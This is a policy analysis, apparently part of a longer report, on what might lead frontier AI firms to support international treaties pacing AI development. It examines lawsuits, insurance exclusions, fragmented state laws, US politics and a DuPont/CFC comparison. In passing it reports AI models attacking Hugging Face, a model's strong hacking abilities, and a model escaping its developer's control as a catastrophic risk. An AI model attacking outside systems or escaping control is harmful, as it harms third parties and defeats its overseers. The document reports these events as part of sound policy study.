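Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October, following Florida, which sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Many of the private suits are in one coordinated California proceeding, but nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel and may well disagree.

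A liability convention reduces this kind of unpredictability, but nearly all of it here is domestic, so Congress could put the claims under one rule without consulting another country. The two foreign tragedies are more relevant because they show that people outside the United States also have reason to sue.

The known settlements have been affordable. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The agreement covered five cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother (Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms.

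In the largest settlement, which a judge approved in July, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic now takes in that much in about eight days. The claim did not concern safety and a safety treaty would not have prevented it, so the settlement adds nothing to L.

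While domestic law was unlikely, the firm in the earlier worked example would support a pacing treaty only if L, measured over ten years, rose from $4 billion to more than $14 billion. Lawsuits over individual deaths would have to become far more numerous or expensive to cause that increase on their own.

### What insurers will cover

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it. They may therefore cover AI losses that nobody considered when setting the price, an exposure insurers call "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

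Insurers worry more about thousands of identical claims arriving together than about the size of a typical claim. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire production run of defective goods. An insurer can normally count on only a few of its customers having a bad year at the same time, but not if they all rely on the same model. Insurers also have little past data for estimating this risk.

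It is too early to say that insurers are generally withdrawing from AI coverage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new AI exclusions, but how widely insurers apply them may only become clear as policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. The head of the insurance broker Marsh, who opposes broad exclusions, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

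These clauses also mainly affect businesses that use AI. They affect developers indirectly, if customers who have lost coverage ask the developer to promise to pay for their losses instead.

AI developers have had trouble buying insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough cover for new AI risks to meet the costs its litigation might bring. Sources disagreed about how much cover it had, but all said it fell far short of the possible claims. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry lacked the capacity to insure model developers and could not afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*).

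Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer could cover, and potentially more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could, Nolan reported. Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that management is worried, though it is consistent with what the brokers say.

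AI firms have kept operating without the insurance. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and it paid part of the copyright settlement from its own funds. Reactor makers refused to build until governments limited their liability, but no AI firm is known to have withheld a model because it couldn't get insurance. Until one does, governments have little reason to offer the firms a treaty.

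### New laws and proposed shields

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an EU directive on liability for AI. It would have helped victims get evidence from AI companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so that October.

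AI firms' exposure to liability in Europe is still growing, because a separate directive on defective products applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable without proof of fault, and it no longer lets countries cap a maker's total liability.

American legislators have moved both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed letting people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, while Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some suits if they publish details of their models and the user is a professional, such as a doctor.

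Firms differ most clearly over an Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage to property. To qualify, a developer must have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's position fits Amodei's view in November that obeying a safety law should not protect a company in court.

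### Where the mechanism breaks

The Illinois bill would protect AI developers more than the tanker treaty protected shipowners, because a qualifying developer would pay nothing for the largest disasters. It also needs approval from only one legislature rather than dozens of governments. A firm that mainly wants to avoid open-ended claims should therefore seek domestic legislation first, as OpenAI did. The global AI governance body that OpenAI proposed in May had no liability element, as Claims Journal described it.

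Firms protected from liability at home may still want protection abroad. American reactor makers wanted it in Europe after they had it in the United States. If Congress blocked suits against AI developers, Canadian or European victims would have more reason to sue in their own courts, which could seize the developer's local revenue. A developer with legal protection at home and large foreign sales is probably the most likely to ask for a liability treaty.

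The United States might not ratify a convention that capped AI firms' liability. It never joined the 1969 convention on oil spill liability or the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, though it later joined a newer nuclear compensation treaty. American courts would not have to apply a cap in a convention the country had not joined. Amoco could not rely on the 1969 convention's cap when it was sued in an American court over the Amoco Cadiz oil spill.

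Even a successful liability treaty would govern compensation, not AI development. The 1969 convention didn't regulate how tankers were built or sailed, and governments wrote a separate treaty, MARPOL, for that. A firm could reach level 4 on the scale of support by accepting a liability treaty that let governments inspect its insurance, while still refusing any limit on its research. A low cap on liability could even make the firm less careful, because it would no longer pay the full cost of the worst outcomes.

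Compulsory insurance might lead AI firms to take more precautions. In LawAI's analogy, each homeowner has too little reason to prevent a fire that might spread next door, but an insurer of the whole neighborhood would pay for every house, so it has good reason to demand precautions. An insurer of several AI firms could likewise insist on tests and audits before covering a new model.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check whether customers were managing their risks. Insurers set prices without making their customers much safer. They could do better with AI, especially if frontier firms had embedded evaluators, but someone would first have to create the same checks that a pacing treaty needs.

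### Liability and DuPont

Fear of lawsuits probably played little part in DuPont's decision. Regulation threatened the business much more than lawsuits did, because people with skin cancer could not show that CFCs had caused their disease, let alone which company's CFCs.

DuPont did pay heavily over a different chemical, C8, which it used to make Teflon and which got into drinking water around a plant in West Virginia. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled for $671 million with about 3,500 plaintiffs, who could trace the chemical in their blood to the plant.

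People suing over chatbots are in a similar position, because the chat log records what the model told the user. They still have to prove that the conversation caused the harm. Victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent may not even be able to find out whose model it was.

### Indicators of growing exposure

The readings are from early December 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Term |
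|---|---|---|
| Suits over harm to consumers | More than 50 against OpenAI in September | L |
| Suits by American states | Nine against OpenAI, in separate courts | L, q |
| Claims over harm abroad | Tumbler Ridge; the death of a Chinese user | L |
| Largest settlement | $1.5 billion, for pirated books | None |
| Exclusions in business policies | Available since January; filings rising, but most policies did not mention AI in September | L |
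| Insurance for developers | Far below possible claims, as of 2025 | L |
| Warnings to investors | Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe | L |
| Domestic shields | OpenAI supported one in Illinois in April; Anthropic opposed it | L |
| Requests for an international liability scheme | None known from a frontier firm | L |

The firms would learn more from a large award to foreign victims than from another rise in the number of suits. The award would show how much a court thinks such harm is worth, and whether a US federal law could protect the firms from such awards.

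## Fragmented national rules and the position of the home government

A frontier AI firm that sells worldwide has to follow a different AI law in each large market, plus several state laws in the United States. A treaty could replace much of this with a single rule. But only the firm's government can sign a treaty, and in late 2026 the US government was rejecting new global rules for AI.

### What fragmentation costs a firm

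Duplicated testing is the simplest burden that fragmented rules create. Massachusetts senators have proposed making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If each evaluation took that long and a second state required its own on a different schedule, a firm could have outside evaluators at work all year.

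Calling these rules a "patchwork" overstates how often they conflict. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, but a developer that reports within 72 hours complies with both. Rules conflict only when one government requires what another forbids, as would happen if European officials demanded test results that Washington had classified.

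Delay is probably more expensive. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023, but users in the EU had to wait until July because Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about privacy. A firm that has only a few months before rivals match its best model can lose a lot of profit during such a delay.

Firms also worry about rivals under lighter rules. A law on sales gives foreign firms no advantage in that market because it applies to everyone who sells there, but a law on development binds only the firms that train models in that country. Parekh describes Amodei's November proposal, under which the government could block an internal training run, as close to a license to train. If the government blocked a run, the American firm would have to stop while foreign developers carried on, and only an international rule could remove that disadvantage.

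The first and third of these costs could change a firm's position, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose six governments each require their own $20 million evaluation of every new model, and a firm releases four models a year. The firm pays $480 million a year for evaluations. With one shared evaluation per model it would pay $80 million, saving $4 billion over ten years. Suppose the separate approvals also delay each release abroad by a month, and each delay costs the firm $200 million in profit. Avoiding those delays would save another $8 billion over the same period. The firm in the earlier worked example stood at −10 when domestic law was unlikely, so a treaty that removed both costs would bring it to +2.

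But governments could remove both costs by accepting each other's test results, without slowing anyone's research. Fragmentation is therefore a good reason to ask for shared standards or matching laws (levels 2 and 3), but not for a treaty on pace. A treaty also wouldn't reduce these costs if countries kept their own laws alongside it.

Published estimates of compliance costs are of little use for judging the burden on frontier firms. A 2021 study for the European Commission, by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, put the cost of setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in €330,000 in about three minutes. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank skeptical of technology regulation, estimated in the same year that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion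 over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the center had misused their figures. In 2022 the center's parent organization estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the American economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. None of these figures covers the testing of frontier models, and a frontier firm's main expense is likely to be the wait for approval.

### The patchwork in late 2026

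| Place | Rule | What it asks of frontier developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Duties began in August 2025; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| California | SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
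| New York | RAISE Act | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Much the same, plus independent verification of key disclosures | Enacted in 2026 |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation by licensed evaluators | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| China | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Limits on sending listed technology abroad | Draft of October 2026 |

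The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay helps the companies that build and use such systems more than it helps the developers of general models, whose duties come from a different part of the law.

China's draft export rules would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported. The draft would therefore add little to an American firm's costs. It could complicate a treaty, though, if foreign evaluators needed Beijing's permission to run a restricted Chinese model on their own computers.

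In early August, the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models, which fills part of the gap in US federal rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

The three state laws closely resemble each other, as Lehane has acknowledged. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, he wrote that California had established the core disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent verification. He warned that "policy creep" could follow, with each state adding extra requirements until developers, especially small ones, spend on compliance what they could have spent on safety.

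Other states and new bills may well prove him right. The sponsors of the three laws have already asked for more. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and said the framework would not replace government action. They described their own laws as the strongest any state had enacted "(so far)".

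People disagree about whether a patchwork of state laws is bad for the public. The technology policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt told Reason that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could make AI models harder to understand. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, thinks many legislatures working in parallel will find better ideas than a single regulator would. He wants a federal minimum for the risks Congress can best handle, with states free to go further.

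### Cheaper ways to a single rule

A firm that wants uniformity has several options that are quicker than a treaty and limit it less.

#### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, and that December President Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws without Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded at the time that any new ban would have to include real federal rules to pass, because supporters needed the votes of seven Democratic senators.

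The Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew a similar lesson from other industries. Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it. The usual bargain is between people who want regulation and an industry that fears multiplying state rules more than a single federal one. The best time for such a bargain is after conflicting laws have begun to spread but before states are deeply committed to them, which describes late 2026 fairly well.

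The FRONTIER Act is the leading attempt at this bargain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that would preempt state laws. Lori Trahan agreed, partly because Claude Mythos had shown strong hacking abilities (LawAI). Their June draft would have overridden those laws for three years, compared with the ten that Republicans had wanted in 2025 (Weinberg).

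Federal legislation is still unlikely to pass. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators working on their own bill disagreed about how far to go. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January, but any bill needs Trump's signature.

#### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's alternative, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass laws that mirror one another and for Congress to later turn the common text into national law. By September, Lehane was also saying that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI had backed independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation.

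OpenAI had already set out the federal half of the plan on 2 June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that if preemption comes first, the state rules will be gone before the federal ones work. Congress can override state laws in a day, but it will take years to agree on ways to measure dangerous capabilities and to create a body of qualified assessors. The critique also points out that the federal evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

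#### Voluntary standards

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says this could make outside assessors' evidence easier to reuse and help national institutions learn to trust each other's work. If regulators in several countries accepted one assessment, the firm would save most of the cost of duplicated tests without taking on a legal duty, and no legislature would have to vote.

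#### Weaker rules abroad

A firm can also lobby each foreign government to relax or postpone its law. The EU's 2026 amendment shows that a large regulator will sometimes do so. Every such delay lowers D, the cost of the rules that a treaty would replace.

All these options reduce a firm's need for a treaty, but federal preemption could also increase it later. If a national law required only American developers to undergo audits, a treaty requiring the same audits would add little to their costs and would bind their foreign rivals too. CFC rules developed in this order. Oregon voted to ban CFC aerosols in 1975, a national ban followed in 1978, and the treaty came after that.

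### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill put the company's June proposals into legal language and had been shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and responds that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

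The June proposals would have let the government block any model that failed its tests. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license, and the developers they assessed could pay them.

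Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

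The argument over preemption was narrower than some of the outrage suggested. The draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but left child-safety laws in place. But it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to restrict than under existing law. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

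In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft paired preemption with a federal law, but its critics thought that law wasn't rigorous. They had a strong case on the power to block a model, because the draft was weaker there than what Anthropic had proposed four months earlier.

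Cimino conceded within days that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. On 7 December he admitted that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a finished bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation.

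Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company seeking protection from a capricious executive branch that has targeted it. This is plausible, since Washington had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June. It also suggests a problem for treaties, because the US government would enforce them on American firms through its own agencies. A firm that fears arbitrary orders at home therefore has a reason to resist strong powers at home or abroad, even if it thinks the risks are real.

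Amodei's later position also weakens the fragmentation argument. If federal law only sets a floor, most of the differences between state laws remain, so Anthropic must have another reason to support international rules.

### Do firms ask for what Washington will accept?

A firm may tailor its requests to what its own government is willing to grant. Asking Washington for something it is bound to refuse uses up goodwill, which a firm needs if it depends on federal contracts, chip policy and permits.

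The firms' retreat in 2025 is the best evidence that their support for binding rules depends on their home government's position. In 2023, when the government was interested in regulating AI, Altman told senators that the most capable models should need a license. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. AI had become more capable since 2023, so if risk alone had driven the firms' requests, they should have asked for stricter rules. Chinese competition is another possible explanation, because DeepSeek had also just released a cheap model that shook confidence in the American lead.

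September 2026 is much harder to explain this way, because the firms openly asked for something their government did not want. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Nine days later, Altman and Amodei still went to the Security Council and asked for common standards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it "with new global governance structure" (ABC News).

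They may have asked because they expected a refusal, like the CFC producers in 1980. But the appeal was risky for Anthropic, whose chief executive was already a "MAGA bogeyman" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI risked less because Altman asked for standards and information sharing, which a US-led body could have provided without a treaty.

#### The White House accord

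On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.) The one-page document calls for each company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give its safety staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent committee of its board review the results.

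Trump called the safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they had no enforcement mechanism, and the president still opposed federal legislation. The commitments are voluntary and concern domestic conduct, so they have no level on the scale of support.

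The signatories and the administration interpreted the text differently. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each called it a start. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and treated the matter as settled. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify any. Basu thinks this keeps a tougher federal regime possible.

The accord supports a weaker version of the idea. Washington's position strongly affects what the firms sign and how they word their requests, as in Altman's "US-led" forum, but it doesn't stop them from asking for more. In the month they signed, OpenAI wanted a mandatory safety law and Anthropic wanted legal control over the pace of development.

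The firms' home government includes Congress as well as the president. Amodei published his five-part plan on 30 November, after Democrats had won Congress, and a federal floor should suit the new majority better than the old one. The timing looks good, but Anthropic had opposed preemption without a federal law since 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic so far as chilly.

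#### The hotline and Trump's remarks in November

The administration was less hostile to talking with Beijing than to building global institutions. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Security Council session, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council confirmed both points, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

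The U.S. and Chinese leaders did not reach a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November officials were still developing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents, and the two governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but neither government had said who would answer the warnings or what would happen next (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

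A working channel would raise v only slightly, because it carries what a government chooses to report. Exchanging test methods could help more, since inspectors can't verify a limit on capabilities until both sides agree on how to measure them.

Trump briefly sounded more open to AI regulation. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", so any firm waiting for permission to ask for a treaty still lacked it.

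Other governments may provide a forum for negotiating international rules, which Washington won't. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards at the G20, which it leads in 2027. Firms could support that effort without waiting for an American initiative. But most of them are American, so standards that Washington rejected would bind them only where they sell abroad, and would add to the patchwork of national rules.

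### DuPont's home government

DuPont preferred a negotiated treaty to the stricter American rule it expected. In 1986 the US government could deliver either, because the EPA was preparing domestic controls while American diplomats negotiated with the Europeans.

The Reagan administration also disliked regulation, which makes the comparison more useful. The threat of domestic regulation survived because it did not depend on the president's views. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and the settlement required the agency to decide on further CFC controls by November 1987. Some of Reagan's officials fought the treaty. The press reported in May 1987 that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, wanted Americans to rely on hats and sunglasses. Reagan still backed the negotiators. A government that opposes regulation in general can still come to support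 a particular treaty, and firms that had planned around its opposition would have little time to adjust.

California, New York and Illinois can pass strict AI laws, but the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so only the federal government can offer firms an international rule. A firm worried about strict state laws therefore first asks Congress to preempt them. In late 2026, the federal government itself was threatening firms with very little regulation. Fragmented rules would give firms a much stronger reason to support a treaty if Congress passed a strict national law and the president then wanted other countries to match it.

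### Indicators

These are the latest readings in early December 2026.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Term |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Three, with similar requirements; Massachusetts is considering a stricter one | D, q |
| Direct conflicts between laws | Few; most differences are in deadlines and audits | D |
| EU rules | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 | D |
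| Federal safety law | FRONTIER Act introduced in July; Trump opposed legislation in September; Democrats control Congress from January | q |
| What firms want from preemption | Anthropic wants a federal floor; OpenAI wants Congress to codify common state rules | D |
| Acceptance of one country's tests in another | Early voluntary work, such as the Appia Foundation | D, v |
| Washington on global rules | Rejected at the Security Council in September; "robust regulation" opposed in November | v |
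| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September; still in development in mid-November | v, slightly |
| A forum led by another government | Britain plans to seek global standards at the G20 in 2027 | v |

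## How early each trigger would be visible

Lead time, the interval between the first visible indicator and the firm's change of position, varies widely between triggers. A state bill can be public for a year or more before it binds an AI firm. Faster research inside a company can stay secret for months after its leaders notice it, so outsiders may see the first indicator only after the firm has changed its position.

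The table lists the triggers roughly from longest to shortest lead time. It separates accidents from research acceleration because different people see them first. The lead times are rough judgments based on very few cases.

| Trigger | What appears first | Who sees it first | Publication schedule | Common false alarm | Lead time for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented rules | A bill or draft regulation | Everyone | Throughout each legislative session | A bill that never passes | One to three years |
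| Liability | A complaint in court, or an exclusion in an insurance policy | Everyone for lawsuits; insurers and brokers for policies | Court dockets daily; most policies yearly | Dozens of suits over a single event | One to several years |
| Falling margins | A cut in list prices | Everyone for prices; the firm for margins | Prices at any time; accounts quarterly | Lower prices that only reflect lower costs | Six months to two years |
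| A lost lead | A rival's test scores | The firms, which also know their unreleased models | With each major release | One strong model, or a change in the test | Weeks to months |
| A serious incident | Strange activity on a network | The developer or the victim | None | A near miss that changes no law | None before the event; weeks to more than a year after it |
| Faster AI research | Internal measurements | The firm | When the firm chooses | Scores that rise because developers trained for the test | Possibly negative |

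### Slow and fast indicators

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and it takes effect in January 2027, which gave developers 22 months' notice. But most bills fail, and the date a bill is introduced can mislead about what prompted it. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The bill also exempts events during structured testing from its reporting duty, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

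Lawsuits are public from the day someone files them, but it takes much longer to learn what they will cost. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the parties agreed to settle 15 months later. Company accounts show financial effects sooner, but still with a delay of months. Anthropic's filing of 2 November covered July to September, so outsiders could have waited four months to see how a price cut in early July affected its revenue.

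Rankings appear much faster but are much noisier. In late October the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best public models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, no Chinese model was in the top ten, partly because the index had changed its test. Anyone who had predicted from the October ranking that American firms would soon want a treaty to hold China back would have had to withdraw the prediction by December.

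If the trigger is research acceleration, the firm may act while outsiders still have only its word that the trigger has occurred. Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in its public August report, but added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November, METR said publicly that Anthropic's models as of 15 July might already have crossed the company's warning threshold. This was 16 weeks after 15 July and nearly 8 weeks after Amodei had called for pacing.

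The indicators that give the most warning are poor guides to when a firm will change its position. State laws, lawsuits and price cuts build up for years, and a firm may respond at any point or not at all. An incident narrows the timing to a matter of months, but nobody can predict when one will happen.

### What an outsider could have known about DuPont in 1985

By the end of 1985, someone who followed CFCs closely could have known that:

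- CFC prices had been flat in real terms for about a decade. The US International Trade Commission published the sales figures needed to work this out.
- American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban.
- The EPA had proposed wider controls in 1980 without adopting them, and an environmental group had sued the agency in 1984 to make it act.
- Governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs.
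- British scientists had reported the ozone hole that May.

This would probably not have been enough to predict DuPont's change of position in September 1986. The company's commercial troubles dated from the late 1970s, yet it had still organized the opposition to the EPA's 1980 proposal. It had also stopped funding research on substitutes, and patenting on them was flat, so the most natural sign of preparation suggested that no change was coming. The lawsuit and the ozone hole were the important new developments. A sensible outsider might have raised their estimate of the chance that DuPont would back treaty limits within two years from, say, 5% to 20%.

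Better signals came in the first half of 1986. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump", as Maxwell and Briscoe recount. EPA head Lee Thomas said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Anyone who took these remarks as a sign that American regulation was coming had a few months' notice.

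Outsiders could not see DuPont's own scientific assessment, which began that June, but anyone with the published models and the industry's production totals could have attempted something similar.

The DuPont case therefore fits the table's order. Commercial and regulatory pressure was visible for years and the shock for 16 months, while the internal finding was never visible. But hindsight makes the case look more predictable than it was. A forecaster who relied on the ozone hole alone would have been right about DuPont but wrong about ICI and Atochem, which had less to fear from regulators at home.

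### Which triggers came early enough in 2026

These are the main events in date order:

- 13 May: Lehane proposes a global body at a press briefing. Bloomberg reported it the same day, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted.
- 10 June: Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the date given by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
- 17 June: AI executives pitch a standards forum at the G7 summit, as Semafor reported that day.
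- 1 July: Altman repeats the proposal in the Financial Times.
- 16 July: Hugging Face reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) identifies its own models as the attackers.
- 28 July: Employees of the AI companies publish their statement on pacing.
- 6 September: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes an essay on the company's website.
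- 9 September: Lehane sets out OpenAI's new policy.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay carries only the month, but Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote on Monday the 14th that it had appeared on Saturday.

The attack cannot have caused the May proposals. It is also very unlikely to have caused those of June and 1 July because, according to OpenAI, its leaders had not yet recognized the warning signs.

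Claude Mythos Preview is a more likely trigger for the early proposals. Anthropic announced the model in April, and its hacking abilities had disrupted White House AI policy by the time Lehane spoke (Claims Journal). Amodei wrote in June that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow (Axios). Mythos affected policy somewhat as an accident would, by making a domestic law more likely.

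Lawsuits, state laws and cheap rival models also came early enough. But the firms had faced all three in 2025, when they were asking for fewer constraints, and the May proposal did not deal with liability or prices. State laws are the most plausible trigger of the three, since OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, built on the "emerging consensus" among them. The exact date in May probably had more to do with diplomacy than with any trigger, since Lehane was answering a question about Trump's summit with Xi.

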